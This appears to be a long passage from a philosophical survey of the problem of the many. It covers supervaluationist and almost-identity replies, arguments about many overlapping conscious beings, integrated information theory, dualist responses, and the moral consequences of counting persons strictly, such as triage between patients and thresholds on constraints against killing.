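Williams (2005) argues in *An Argument for the Many* that people who explain vagueness by supervaluation should not use it to reduce the candidates to one. Suppose a row of peaks starts with Kilimanjaro and ends with Glastonbury Tor, a low hill in England, and each peak is at most ten metres lower than the one before. Kilimanjaro is a mountain and the Tor is not, so by ordinary logic a mountain must stand next to a non-mountain somewhere. There is a cutoff on every precisification of "mountain", so this claim is true under supervaluation. Yet it sounds incredible, which is why the sorites paradox is so tempting.

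Supervaluationists such as Rosanna Keefe explain the reaction as a confusion. There is definitely a cut-off somewhere, but people hear this as the false claim that some particular pair of peaks definitely has the cut-off between them.

Williams points out that this explanation fails if only one Kilimanjaro candidate is a mountain on each precisification. Then no candidate is a mountain on all of them, so nothing is definitely a mountain. If people regularly confused the two kinds of claim, they would also balk at "There are mountains", and they don't. They also readily accept that a mountain stands next to a non-mountain in a row that contains only Kilimanjaro and the Tor. The claim that people supposedly hear is false for both the short row and the long one, so its falsity cannot explain why only the long row troubles them.

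Williams concludes that every Kilimanjaro candidate is a mountain on every precisification, and that we count mountains by almost-identity. This conclusion adds no objects, because both sides believe in the same billions of overlapping masses of rock and disagree only about what to call them. Mena (2014), in *The Sorites Meets the Many*, finds a similar conflict for any word that is both vague and subject to the problem of the many.

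The argument shows that two popular ideas are incompatible, but it does not show which is wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones keeps the vagueness solution to the problem of the many and gives up the claim that people make this confusion.

In *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many*, López de Sa (2013) finds it disturbing in itself that, on the supervaluationist view, nothing is definitely a cat. In a series that begins with Tibbles and ends with a robot pet, each animal having one more artificial organ than the last, the animals near the beginning ought to be clear cats and those in the middle borderline. But if only one candidate is a cat on each precisification, every candidate in Tibbles's place is borderline too. Vann McGee drew the general conclusion that nothing definitely satisfies even the word "man". López de Sa grants that someone may yet explain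 this away. Until someone does, a supervaluationist who wants to protect persons has to say that there is definitely a person to protect but nothing is definitely that person.

Another objection is that precisifications are arbitrary. McKinnon (2002), in *Supervaluations and the problem of the many*, argues that supervaluations don't solve the puzzle, and that the same points count against the theory that vague words have exact boundaries we cannot know. Weatherson (2003), in *Many Many Problems*, discusses McKinnon's example of an exhibition of 2,547 coins. Each coin has millions of candidates, so a precisification must assign one candidate to each number in the catalogue. If the assignment must follow some principle, such as a shared intrinsic feature, there are too few precisifications to account for all the vagueness. If it can be random, one thing will be a coin and another almost exactly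 like it will not, for no good reason.

Weatherson answers that it depends on what counts as a good reason. If only intrinsic features count, the way we ordinarily classify coins already breaks the rule. A Boston subway token is more like an American penny than a seven-sided British 20p piece is, but the 20p piece is a coin and the token is not. If history also counts, then something is a coin because its maker intended it to be used as one. On each precisification, the maker's intention is about exactly one candidate, so every choice is principled. This answer is weaker than it seems, because the intention is no more about one candidate than another until a precisification selects one.

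Weatherson argues differently about natural things. Sometimes it is unclear whether two neighbouring peaks are two mountains or one mountain with two peaks. Whichever we decide, we will count either a single peak or the whole made up of both as a mountain, but not the other, even though there is no deep difference between them. So it was wrong to demand a principled difference between every mountain and every non-mountain. Since nobody designed human beings for a use, a supervaluationist would need this second reply for persons. The reply accepts some arbitrariness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that every theory will probably have to do that somewhere.

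Stephen Schiffer's objection concerns reports of what people say. Alice points and says, "There is where Harold and I first danced the rumba". Later Bob points the same way and tells Carla, "There is where Alice said she and Harold first danced the rumba". Bob's statement is surely true. But "there" could mean any of a huge number of precise places, and Schiffer argues that Bob's statement is true on every precisification only if Alice said of each of those places that it was where they first danced.

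Weatherson replies that a precisification makes the whole language exact at once, not one sentence at a time. Each precisification assigns the same place to Bob's "there" as to Alice's, so Bob reports her correctly on all of them. There is independent support for this. If Alice had pointed the same way that evening and said "Harold and I never danced the rumba there", she would have contradicted herself. If each sentence had its own precisifications, we could not say that one of her two statements must be false.

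Weatherson also explains where the links come from. Lewis held elsewhere that words tend to refer to the more *natural* of the things they might refer to. No cat candidate is more natural than the rest, but each precisification treats one as if it were, and the same ranking fixes what "Tibbles", "cat" and "that" refer to and what our thoughts are about. On this account, nobody who thinks about Kilimanjaro is thinking of a mass of rock that includes a certain atom at its base rather than one that excludes it. Weatherson accepts this and doesn't believe that supervaluationism is quite true, but maintains that the replies work for any theory that keeps classical logic and locates vagueness in words and other representations.

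### Trouble for counting by almost-identity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hud Hudson objects that people also know how to count by strict identity, and that when they do, there still seems to be one cloud in the sky. A defender of Lewis can reply that hardly anyone counts strictly except in metaphysics, where the answer "millions" has some appeal. This reply is easier to accept for clouds than for persons, because the strict number of persons might matter if each of them has moral claims.

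López de Sa thinks that almost-identity, suitably generalised, does not need supervaluation. The generalisation comes from a footnote in Lewis's essay. A square with both diagonals drawn contains eight triangles on a strict count, four small and four large. Lewis defends the answer "four", because there are four triangles that do not overlap one another, and every other triangle overlaps at least one of them. By this rule, there is exactly one house if there is a house and no other house is wholly separate from it. Fred then has one house even if the building with the garage and the building without it are both houses.

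López de Sa agrees that we need supervaluation to explain why "Tibbles has hair 17" is neither true nor false. But this only shows that the name "Tibbles" is vague. It can be unsettled which of many things the name refers to even if each of them is definitely a cat.

Counting by non-overlap doesn't always give a single number. The two halves of the square on either side of one diagonal are triangles that do not overlap, and every triangle in the figure overlaps one of them, so "two" is as correct as "four". The candidates for a single person avoid this problem because they all share a core, so the answer can only be "one". But Lewis's twins who share a finger also overlap, so the rule as it stands would count them as one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that someone can have three ways of getting from home to the office even though all three start at the same front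 door and end on the same stairs. López de Sa speaks of "relevant" overlap, which allows such cases to be excluded but does not explain what makes an overlap relevant.

C. S. Sutton argues that whether we count candidates as one depends on whether they share a function. Francescotti (2019), in *Maximality, Function, and the Many*, describes two of her cases. In the first, two semi-detached houses share a wall so thick that it makes up 95 percent of their parts, yet we still count two houses. In the second, conjoined twins of an alien species share most of a brain, but each has a small region of its own that does the reflective thinking, so we count two brains and two minds. Sutton concludes that we treat two candidates for a kind of thing as one when they share enough parts that their functions also largely coincide.

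Sutton's proposal counts persons correctly. Twins who share a finger lead separate lives and count as two, while candidates that differ by a flake of skin breathe, walk and talk with the same organs and count as one. But because the candidates share these functions, the proposal doesn't determine whether the person's boundary includes the flake.

David Liebesman attributes the looseness to the noun rather than to the counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Yves Klein's painting *Blue Monochrome*, which has one colour in it, although blue and ultramarine are both in it and are different colours. In "one colour", the word "colour" normally covers only colours that do not overlap in this way. In "every shade of a colour is a colour", it covers them all. If "cloud" behaves similarly, each of the eight claims that produced the puzzle is true on some natural reading.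 On the reading that excludes overlap, there is at most one cloud (claim 3), but it is false that if one collection makes up a cloud, they all do (claim 7). On the inclusive reading, claim 7 is true and claim 3 is false. The contradiction comes from switching between the readings.

Liebesman's proposal explains why all eight claims sound right and avoids the charge that everyday counting is strictly false. But for the person with two loose flakes, "person" has four restricted readings, each covering just one candidate. A rule against intruding on "a person" would use either one of these readings or the inclusive one, and the proposal gives no reason to prefer any of the four.

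Hawley asks what Lewis gains by calling overlap a kind of identity, since degrees of overlap could support loose counting without being called identity. Hawley's explanation is that Lewis needed a defence against the charge of extravagance, because his theory implies that there are far more cat-like objects than we ordinarily think. If these objects are almost identical to one another, each new one adds almost nothing. But Hawley points out that this is no reason to believe in any of them, and that many small additions add up to a large one.

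### What almost-identity does not guarantee

Lewis admits that almost-identity lacks two features of strict identity. If A is identical to B and B is identical to C, then A is identical to C. And if A is identical to B, whatever is true of A is true of B. Both differences matter to anyone who wants to protect a person by protecting one candidate.

Lewis notes that many steps of almost-identity can connect two things that have no part in common. He hopes this doesn't happen among the actual candidates on the mat, but says that even there almost-identity isn't completely guaranteed to carry over from one candidate to the next. That depends on how much the cats differ and how much difference we allow, and we have sensibly left both undecided.

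Suppose we rank the 1,000 loose hairs and consider five candidates, which include none of them, the first 250, the first 500, the first 750 and all 1,000. Suppose also that two things are almost identical if they differ by at most 500 hairs. All five candidates are almost identical to the middle one, so by Lewis's reformulation there is one cat. But the candidates with none and all of the loose hairs differ by 1,000 hairs, so they are not almost identical to each other. A guard who protected one candidate and everything almost identical to it would protect all five by starting from the middle one, but only three by starting from either end.

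How close two things are also depends on what we measure. Hawley imagines an object called Orlando whose smallest parts are of very unequal sizes. Orla has all of Orlando's parts except one large one, and Otis has all except two tiny ones. Orla is closer to Orlando if we count shared parts, but Otis is much closer if we compare the space they fill. Hawley suggests that shared space may be the better guide to whether two things have similar ordinary properties.

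Lewis also admits that it is hard to name any salient respect in which almost identical things must be exactly alike, though he expects them to be very similar in size, shape, weight, location, behaviour and even who owns them. They can differ in whether they are the target of an intrusion, as the four candidates do when the stranger takes only the first flake.

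## Is the problem harder for conscious beings than for clouds?

It makes no practical difference whether there are strictly millions of clouds where we count one, and Lewis's loose counting lets us go on saying "one". By 2004 Unger thought people were different. He had given up the view that there are no people and now took his own existence as beyond doubt, so he had to choose between one conscious being and many. *Mental manyism* is the view that many conscious beings exist where we count one. Unger found it incredible, and others have since argued that anyone who takes human beings to be material objects is committed to it.

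### Many digesters and many tasters

Unger imagines eating a piece of sweet chocolate. He has many overlapping digestive systems, which differ by an electron here or a hydrogen atom there, and each is digesting the chocolate. This is odd but harmless, because whether we speak of one process of digestion or billions seems to be only a choice of words. But the chocolate also tastes sweet to him, and whether one being or billions of overlapping beings are tasting it doesn't feel like a choice of words.

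He attributes this partly to the privacy of experience. Each of us supposes that nobody else is having exactly these experiences now. Another person in the room lacks the tingle in my left foot and sees the room from a different angle. If mental manyism is true, that supposition is false for everyone, because billions of beings are having the experiences each of us takes to be ours alone, and when two friends talk, billions of beings confide in billions of others.

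So far this argument mostly describes a reaction. Unger tries to strengthen it with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain to relieve epilepsy. In a simplified version of real experiments, a patient feels a cube with the right hand and a sphere with the left, both out of sight, then writes "cube" with the right hand and "sphere" with the left. Perhaps there are two experiencers here, but nobody supposes that billions felt only the cube and billions only the sphere, although each half of the brain has as many candidates as a cloud. Unger infers that to avoid this conclusion we must accept a natural limit on how many experiencers a brain can support. The case shows how firmly we believe in such a limit, but we might be counting loosely, as we do with clouds.

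### A cat, a dog or a horse

Unger thought choosing raised a worse problem than tasting. He chooses whether to imagine a cat, a dog or a horse, with no strong preference, and picks the cat. If there are billions of choosers in his chair, each has its own power to choose, and it would be an astounding coincidence if nearly all of them picked the cat too. If two billion people around the world did that, we would suspect mass hypnosis. The person with two loose flakes of skin has only four candidates. Even so, the chance that four independent choosers all pick the same animal is 1 in 27. For twenty choosers, it is less than one in a billion.

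Supposing that the choosers make different choices is no better. In a second round, he writes that he is imagining a dog. Only one word appears on the page, so if the choices differed, millions who chose the cat or the horse must have watched their own hand write "dog". He considers whether the majority might decide what the hand writes, and dismisses the idea as absurd.

The argument works only if the candidates choose independently. Two people can choose differently because they have different brains, but the four candidates share one brain, and the flakes that distinguish them play no part in its activity. If events in the brain settle which animal a person imagines, the same events settle it for all four, so their agreement is not surprising. Chance in the brain would not make their choices differ either, because if a random event in one neuron tips the decision towards the dog, all four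 share that neuron.

Unger derives independence from a view of free choice on which nothing physical fixes what a real chooser chooses. In the first version of the case, he even stipulates that the imagining has no physical cause. His problem is therefore serious for someone who believes both that people have such a power and that every material candidate has its own. A materialist who thinks that people choose with their brains has no reason to grant that anyone has this power.

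The four candidates may share a single choice. *The problem of too many mental tokens reconsidered* examines whether overlapping thinkers share the same mental states or have separate ones that are exactly alike. It argues that surplus mental states are a real problem, at least when one person divides into two. But even if the four candidates make four separate choices, choices with the same cause will still agree.

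### From "I am material" to many conscious beings

Segal (2025), in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, gives an argument that does not depend on choosing. His "materialism" is only the claim that human beings are material objects. It leaves open whether consciousness is itself a physical property. He puts the argument in the first person, since each of us can run it for ourselves:

1. If I am material, some collection of particles composes me.
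2. If so, very many slightly different collections also compose objects, each of which differs from me by at most a few particles.
3. If there are such objects, then, since I am conscious, they are all conscious too, and they are distinct from me and from one another.
4. If so, there are very many conscious beings where I am.

So if I am material, many conscious beings are where I am. Segal denies that there are many, and concludes that I am not material. He doesn't defend this denial at length, but bases it on the absurd moral and practical consequences that others have drawn from mental manyism.

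A parallel argument about a tree leads to the conclusion that there are either many trees or none. Most philosophers think this argument has a flaw, and they will expect the argument about conscious beings to have the same one. Segal agrees that some replies to the tree argument would also work for conscious beings. If Markosian is right about brute facts, premise 2 is false. If matter constitutes a person without being identical to the person, premise 1 is false. Hudson's account of parthood at a region would undermine the claim in premise 3 that the objects are distinct. Segal finds all three replies hard to maintain even for trees. He concentrates on supervaluation and vague objects, which he thinks may well work for trees but not for us.

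### Why supervaluation may work only for trees

A thing is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that thing. Rejecting premise 3 by supervaluation requires saying that exactly one candidate is conscious on each precisification of "conscious", just as exactly one is a tree on each precisification of "tree".

Segal argues that consciousness in this sense has no borderline cases. A woozy person has a fuzzy experience, but definitely has one. We seem unable to imagine a creature halfway between having experiences and having none. Vague words also allow comparisons, as when we say one man is balder than another. But there can't be more or less "something it is like" to be a creature, although one creature can be aware of more than another. If this is right, each candidate is definitely conscious or definitely not. If none of them is conscious, nobody is in the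 chair. If one is, so are the rest, because they don't differ in any way that matters to consciousness.

A supervaluationist could answer that this is the wrong sort of borderline case. The candidates for a tree are tied rather than stunted, and "tree" is undecided among them. Our failure to imagine a half-conscious creature doesn't show that fully functioning candidates cannot tie. Segal replies that a candidate that is only indeterminately a tree is still less of a tree than one with perfectly clear boundaries would be, so "tree" must allow for degrees even here. This reply seems strained, because the tied candidates lack nothing that a tree needs.

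Cutter gives a stronger reply in *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism*. Perhaps it can be indeterminate whether a garden snail has faint experience or none. But suppose a person is in terrible pain, and only one candidate is conscious on each precisification. Then it is indeterminate, for every candidate, whether it is in agony or feels nothing. That is much harder to believe than the claim about the snail, whether or not the indeterminacy comes from a tie.

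Segal also doubts that anything in the meaning of "conscious" could limit each chair to one conscious being. Lewis needed the meaning of "cat" to impose a similar limit, and perhaps the meaning of "person" does so for persons. But two overlapping things can both be blue, and Segal thinks the meaning of "conscious" also allows overlap, because being conscious seems to be an intrinsic property. It is hard to see how what lies just outside a thing could determine whether there is something it is like to be that thing.

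Supervaluationists can say that Tibbles is definitely a cat while denying that anything is definitely a cat, because it is indeterminate which candidate the name "Tibbles" refers to. Segal maintains that the reference of "I" is determinate when somebody thinks "I am conscious", because the word's whole function is to let the thinker refer to itself. If so, something in the chair is definitely conscious, and so is everything relevantly like it. He imagines God announcing that only the particles in candidate 45 will survive. It seems that I could hope to be candidate 45, or fear that I am probably not, and neither attitude would make much sense if "I" referred to all the candidates at once.

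The fear is less natural than it sounds. If God destroyed only the second flake in the case of the two flakes, hardly anyone would worry about which of the four candidates they were, because people expect to survive losing a flake of skin. Someone frightened by the announcement must already believe that a person is one exact candidate and dies if that candidate is destroyed.

Segal reports that Sutton and Luke Roelofs argue that if mental states are physical states, overlapping thinkers share the very same thoughts, and "I" refers ambiguously to all of them. Segal answers that the thinkers may have distinct thoughts, and that even if they share a thought, each might use it to refer only to itself. Neither side can prove its point without a theory of what thoughts are. But Segal needs only one of his three claims for his case against supervaluation: that consciousness is never borderline,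 that it is intrinsic, or that "I" is definite.

### A vague person among precise bodies

If a person is one vague object, as van Inwagen holds, then no collection of particles definitely composes the person, so premise 1 fails. Segal asks whether the precise objects exist alongside the vague one.

Suppose they do. The person with two loose flakes is a vague object, and the four precise candidates also exist. It is indeterminate whether the person has exactly the same parts as, say, the candidate with only the first flake. Segal assumes that things with the same parts are identical, so it is also indeterminate whether the person is that candidate. He then uses a principle that van Inwagen accepts. If it is indeterminate whether two things are identical, one cannot definitely have a property that the other definitely lacks, since that would settle that they are different. The person is definitely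 conscious, so the candidate does not definitely lack consciousness. If consciousness has no borderline cases, the candidate must definitely have it. The same reasoning applies to the other three candidates, so there are five conscious beings.

Van Inwagen denies that the precise objects exist, but Segal argues that he can't hold their existence to be *definitely* false. If the person's boundary is vague, it is not definitely false that the particles of a given candidate compose the person, and so not definitely false that they compose something. But if they do compose something, so do the particles of every other candidate, because one particle more or less can't make the difference between there being an object and there being none. So it is not definitely false that there are many conscious beings in the chair. Segal thinks this conclusion is nearly as absurd as mental manyism. But it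 is much weaker, and a materialist who already believes in vague persons may be willing to accept that their number is slightly vague too.

### Letting only the maximum be conscious

If consciousness is a maximal property, as Sider argued, a candidate inside a larger conscious being has only the intrinsic component of consciousness, which Sider calls "consciousness\*". Cutter, borrowing a phrase from Kant, calls this "a wretched subterfuge". Something intrinsically just like a person in agony is no better off for being inside a slightly larger thing.

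Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* of consciousness has a rule that, unlike maximality, can choose between two candidates when neither is part of the other. The theory defines a quantity, Φ, that roughly measures how much a system constrains its own past and future states through the connections among its parts. Under the theory's *exclusion postulate*, a system is conscious only if it has more Φ than every system that overlaps it, larger or smaller. Two candidates that each lack a particle the other has could differ slightly in Φ, and only the one with more Φ could be conscious. Φ looks like the selection principle that Unger asked for, although nobody has calculated it for a real brain. However, the theory locates the conscious system in the cortex towards the back of the brain, so its boundary is not the body's. A part has to contribute to how the system works, so a loose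 flake of skin would be excluded.

If only the overlapping system with the most Φ is conscious, then consciousness is not intrinsic. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, compares having the most Φ to being the tallest person in the room, which someone can stop being when a taller person walks in. Suppose that engineers wire brains together in a grid, and each new brain raises the grid's Φ without changing the Φ of the individual brains. At some point, perhaps with the trillionth brain, the grid's Φ exceeds that of any individual brain. According to the theory, every brain in the grid then instantly stops being conscious as an individual, even though the new connection is far away and has had no effect on most of them. Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, similarly concludes that one physical system can be conscious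 while an exact physical duplicate is not.

Mørch argues that rival theories face the same difficulty, because almost any theory of consciousness has to give up one of three claims:

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems do not overlap other conscious systems.
- Consciousness consists in more fundamental properties, such as physical ones.

If both flakes fell off, the core alone would be a conscious person. If consciousness consists in something physical and intrinsic, the core already has it, so the core is conscious now, inside a larger conscious being. The exclusion postulate rules out this overlap, but it requires giving up the first claim. Without the postulate, the theory would imply widespread overlapping consciousness, since social groups and even the solar system have some Φ. Mørch suggests that it might be best to reject the third claim and say that a maximum of Φ goes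 with consciousness but is not what consciousness consists in.

### Are souls a cheaper solution?

Cutter also rejects the third claim, and argues that the problem of the many gives everyone a reason to reject it. He says that if physicalism is true, at least one candidate is conscious, and if one is, many are. But there is only one conscious being in your chair, so he concludes that physicalism is false.

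Much of the support for the middle step comes from the distinction between what causes a difference and what the difference consists in. One more straw can cause a camel's back to break, but the difference between a healthy camel and one with a shattered spine can't consist in a minute difference in their particles. Similarly, a stray atom might cause one candidate to be in agony while another feels nothing, but the difference between agony and feeling nothing can't consist in the atom. Physicalists hold that it would have to consist in the atom, since they think there are only physical differences for it to consist in.

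Dualists can use causal laws alone to explain why there is only one conscious subject. On one version, the laws of nature link all the candidates to a single immaterial subject, and none of the candidates is conscious. On another, there are no immaterial subjects, and the laws give one candidate, perhaps at random, the non-physical property of being conscious. Either way, there is one subject, and its consciousness is intrinsic. Cutter therefore thinks dualists can avoid the problem more easily than physicalists.

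He admits that dualism alone doesn't deliver this result, because the laws could just as well have given each candidate its own soul. He also concedes that a physicalist who denies that every collection of particles composes something can arguably avoid the near-coincident candidates. Against that physicalist, he has to rely on other rivals, such as the brain. Another problem, which Mørch points out, is that if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a non-physical consciousness seems to have no effect on what people do. Unger urged philosophers to take souls more seriously but admitted that he could not yet believe in them himself.

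Bynoe and Jones, in *Solitude without Souls* (2013), argue that the soul's immateriality plays no part in the solution. A rule that nearly coincident human bodies all interact with the same soul ensures that there is one subject, and a materialist can adopt a matching rule. They propose that all the nearly coincident human bodies in one place make up a single material thing, an "Experiencer", and that only Experiencers have minds. An Experiencer is therefore the union of the candidates, so the person with two loose flakes would include both.

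But why would this thing be conscious, when a candidate inside it that lacks only one flake is not? Bynoe and Jones answer that it belongs to a different kind, as a statue differs in kind from its clay, and that no deeper explanation is available. They also argue that a small difference can accompany a large one, as when a little more uranium-235 brings a lump to critical mass. That comparison helps less than they hope, because critical mass is a matter of cause and effect. They accept that their view is incompatible with *microphysicalism*, the idea that facts about the smallest particles explain everything else, and conclude that Unger refuted only microphysicalism.

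The proposal also assumes that it is clear which parts are borderline. If it isn't, the extent of the union is unclear too, and there will be many candidates for the Experiencer. Bynoe and Jones set this possibility aside because philosophers disagree about whether such second-order vagueness exists. That is fair in a reply to Unger, who denies that his puzzle is about vagueness, but in real bodies the borderline zone of loose skin and half-absorbed water has no sharp edge.

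### Accepting the many

A materialist can also accept that there are many conscious beings in the chair and try to make this seem less strange. Roelofs argues that experiences can be unified *between* subjects, much as one person's sights and sounds are unified in a single field of experience. He thinks ordinary perception gives us an adequate grasp of what this would be like. If the four candidates share a single experience of tasting the chocolate, we no longer have to picture billions of separate, private minds. Whether they can share it depends on what an experience is. Cutter notes that if an experience is a particular subject's having a certain property at a certain time, different subjects automatically have different experiences.

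If there are many of everything, it is also unclear how anyone can think about one thing in particular. Openshaw considers Alice, who looks at Tibbles and thinks "That is ginger". Nothing about her eyesight or attention favours one candidate over the rest. He concludes that her single act of thinking expresses many contents, each about exactly one cat. She isn't thinking about the cats as a group, so she would be wrong to think "That is many cats". Because the candidates look the same, the contents of any thought she bases on seeing them are either all true or all false.

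Openshaw doesn't discuss "I", but the idea extends to it easily. When the person with two loose flakes thinks "I am tired", the thought would have four contents, each about a different thinker, and all four would be true. The thought "I include the first flake" would be true for two thinkers and false for the other two. So the existence of many thinkers would matter for people's thoughts about the exact position of their own boundary, but for almost nothing else they think about themselves.

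### Evidence from the bathroom scales

Builes and Hare consider unusual evidence against a combination of three views: every collection of material things composes something, people consist of finitely many smallest parts, and whether a thing is conscious depends only on its intrinsic properties. Together these views imply that a person's body contains an enormous number of conscious beings, and that larger people contain far more of them, because each additional smallest part roughly doubles the number of collections. One of the two philosophers is about 20 kilograms heavier than the other, a difference of some 2 × 10^27 atoms. The heavier one therefore has at least 2^(2 × 10^27) times as many parts, and presumably more conscious parts by a similarly vast factor.

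They compare this with waking up in one of two prisons, without knowing which. It is equally likely that the west prison has 99 times as many prisoners as the east one and that the two have equal numbers. The chances, out of 200, are:

| | I am in the west prison | I am in the east prison |
|---|---|---|
| The west has 99 times as many prisoners | 99 | 1 |
| The numbers are equal | 50 | 50 |

A prisoner who learns they are in the east prison should give the lopsided hypothesis only a 1 in 51 chance. If they learned they were in the west prison, its chance would rise to 99 in 149, or about two in three.

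If the package is true, nearly all the conscious beings on Earth are parts of the largest conscious animal, presumably some whale. But I am not part of that whale, so by the reasoning about the prisons, I should be almost certain that the package is false. A lighter person should be more certain of this than a heavier one.

Builes and Hare both reject this argument but disagree about what is wrong with it. The lighter author denies that learning *who I am* should change my confidence in a theory about what the world contains. The heavier author objects to counting each conscious being as a separate possibility for who I might be, because all the conscious parts of one person are aware of exactly the same things. On this view, I have only two possibilities to weigh, being in the heavier author's chair or being in the lighter author's, however many conscious beings each chair holds.

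## If there are many persons in one place, does their number change what is owed?

Builes and Hare use the vast number of candidates in a large body as evidence against a theory. If every candidate is conscious, that number also bears on how we should treat people, because it usually seems better to help more beings than fewer. Jonathan Simon formulated this idea as a principle of *hedonic beneficence*, which Cutter quotes: other things equal, we ought to choose an option that relieves the pain of more experiencers over one that gives equal relief to fewer.

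### Why the larger patient would come first

Suppose a doctor has one dose of painkiller and two patients, Ann and Ben, in equal pain. Ann has ten loose flakes of skin, and Ben, who is bigger, has twelve. If we ignore all other borderline parts and allow any combination of flakes, there are 2^10 = 1,024 candidates in Ann's bed and 2^12 = 4,096 in Ben's. If all of them are in pain, hedonic beneficence requires the doctor to treat Ben.

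Ben has only 20 percent more flakes than Ann but four times as many candidates, because each extra flake doubles the number. If he had twenty flakes, twice as many as Ann, he would have 1,024 times as many candidates. If every candidate had to include exactly half of the flakes, Ann would have 252 candidates and Ben 924, still a ratio of nearly four to one.

The result is far more extreme for real bodies. On the earlier cautious estimate, a 70-kilogram body has about seven billion borderline atoms. Someone with 1 percent more would have 70 million extra, and so 2^70,000,000 times as many candidates, a number with about 21 million digits. Pruss (2025) concludes in a blog post that we should always relieve the pain of one much larger person rather than the equal pain of two smaller ones, which undercuts the idea of treating people equally. By the same reasoning, a person with just 33 more borderline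 parts than anybody else would count for more than the other eight billion or so people alive combined.

Strictly, priority depends on the number of borderline parts, and size matters only because larger bodies tend to have more of them. Someone peeling from sunburn might therefore have priority over a larger patient with healthy skin, and could lose it if a bath washed off the loose skin.

Segal gives three more examples. If two patients need the same kidney and are otherwise alike, we should give it to the one with the greater surface area. Someone deciding whether to donate a kidney would have to think as if millions of others would automatically suffer the same discomfort, and would also die if the operation went wrong. Someone deciding whether to bungee jump would have to take the decision as seriously as if millions of others would share the thrill, but would also die if the cord broke.

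Segal admits that the donor also has a reason to donate, since a successful transplant would save millions. When donor and recipient have equally many candidates, the reasons for and against donating get stronger together. But if Ben gave Ann a kidney, 4,096 people would undergo surgery to save 1,024. The bungee jump differs from the transplants because we normally think adults may risk their own lives for fun. If there are many people in the harness, the jumper is also risking other people's lives.

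Segal and Cutter treat such consequences as evidence that there are not many conscious beings in one place. Cutter agrees that it would be backwards to conclude that recycling helps the environment because otherwise we would have no duty to recycle, but thinks that a sufficiently basic moral belief can count against a metaphysical theory. For example, someone might reject the theory that only masses of atoms exist, and that none can exist without all its parts, because on that theory nobody would be bound by a promise made last month. That seems fair, but the absurdity of favouring Ben shows only that some premise is false. The mistake could lie in hedonic beneficence, or in how we apply it, rather than in the belief in many subjects.

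### Constraints that give way

A boundary constraint forbids an intrusion even when the intrusion would do more good than harm. But Cutter points out that many people who accept constraints think they give way when enough is at stake. The same goes for *prerogatives*, which permit us not to do what would be best. Perhaps I needn't let myself be tortured to spare two other people, but must if that is the only way to spare a million. A new count of subjects can move a case across such a threshold.

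Counting everyone as the same number of persons can change what is owed if there is a threshold. Some comparisons stay the same, however. If one action relieves one person and another relieves two, doubling everyone gives two and four, and it is still better to help the larger group.

Suppose a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. A constraint forbids killing an unwilling person unless this saves at least a million more lives than it takes. On the ordinary count, the killing would save only four more lives than it takes, far too few for the constraint to permit it. Now suppose that every candidate is a person. In one case, the healthy person and the five patients have 20 borderline parts each. In another, the healthy person has 20 and each patient has 30.

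| How we count | Lives taken | Lives saved | Net gain | Lives saved per life taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person per body | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 20 borderline parts each | 1,048,576 | 5,242,880 | 4,194,304 | 5 |
| Victim 20, each patient 30 | 1,048,576 | 5,368,709,120 | 5,367,660,544 | 5,120 |

If each of the six people has 20 borderline parts, the net gain is over four million persons. That gain overrides the constraint, so the surgeon may kill, even though only our way of counting the six people has changed.

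A constraint could instead have a ratio as its threshold, and give way only if the killing saves at least 1,000 lives for each life it takes. Equal multiplication leaves the ratio at five to one, so the killing remains forbidden. But in the unequal case the ratio rises to 5,120 to one, so this constraint gives way too. If the victim had 30 borderline parts and the patients 20 each, the killing would take over a billion lives to save about five million, so we could condemn it without a constraint.

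Someone might answer that people who set a threshold of a million were thinking of a million ordinary human beings, so the threshold should be multiplied by the same factor as the number of persons. This works when every human being has the same number of candidates. When the numbers differ, no single factor works, and the only way to preserve the intended threshold is to count each human being as one.

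### Counting sufferers loosely

Luke Roelofs recommends counting experiencers by almost-identity, as Lewis counts cats. Segal reports him as holding that hedonic beneficence is true only if we count this way. The doctor then has one sufferer in each bed and no reason to prefer Ben. Roelofs adds that everyday morality doesn't settle whether to count strictly or loosely, because people assume that both methods give the same number.

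Segal replies that he sees no reason to count loosely when deciding what would do the most good. He claims only that strict counting is overwhelmingly plausible once somebody raises the question, not that everyday morality requires it. He is reporting little more than an intuition, which Roelofs doesn't share.

The doctor cannot relieve one of Ben's candidates without relieving them all, but this fact alone does not support Roelofs. If a single switch controls the electric shocks given to a hundred prisoners in separate cells, nobody can spare one prisoner without sparing the rest, yet there are clearly a hundred victims. Unlike the prisoners, Ben's candidates also share the brain that is in pain. C. S. Sutton's proposal that we count overlapping things as one when their functions largely coincide would fit this difference, but it would still have to explain why a being in agony adds nothing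 to the badness of the situation merely because it shares its brain with another.

### Counting pains instead of sufferers

Perhaps only the number of pains matters, and Ben's 4,096 candidates share just one. Cutter replies that this treats subjects as mere containers for valuable or harmful experiences, and that if A is in intense pain, it would surely be worse to make B feel that very same pain too.

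This is persuasive if B would otherwise have been comfortable, but less so for Ben's candidates, because none of them would have been comfortable while the others suffered.

Cutter's other answer is that pains multiply as well. Suppose a pain is an event in the brain made up of many smaller events, such as neurons firing and particles moving. If we leave out the movement of one particle, the remaining event seems to qualify equally well as a pain. There are then many overlapping pains, for the same reason that there are many overlapping clouds. A defender can count these pains as one because they are almost identical, but this is loose counting again, so counting pains doesn't avoid the dispute between Roelofs and Segal.

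The question of shared experiences also arises where there are clearly two subjects. In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk based on joint work with Roelofs, Sebo describes conjoined twins whose brains are connected and who report seeing through each other's eyes. He suggests that conscious AI systems, if any ever exist, could be connected far more extensively. If two minds share a single pleasure, he is inclined to count it once, but also to count any further pleasure that each mind takes in having it. For Ben, this gives the ordinary total, because his candidates would share the further feelings too.

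Sebo doesn't regard the matter as settled. In *Overlapping minds and the hedonic calculus*, Roelofs and Sebo (2024) consider how neurotechnology might connect brains so that two subjects share a single feeling. They find it extremely hard to say how to count such a feeling, because different examples prompt different intuitions.

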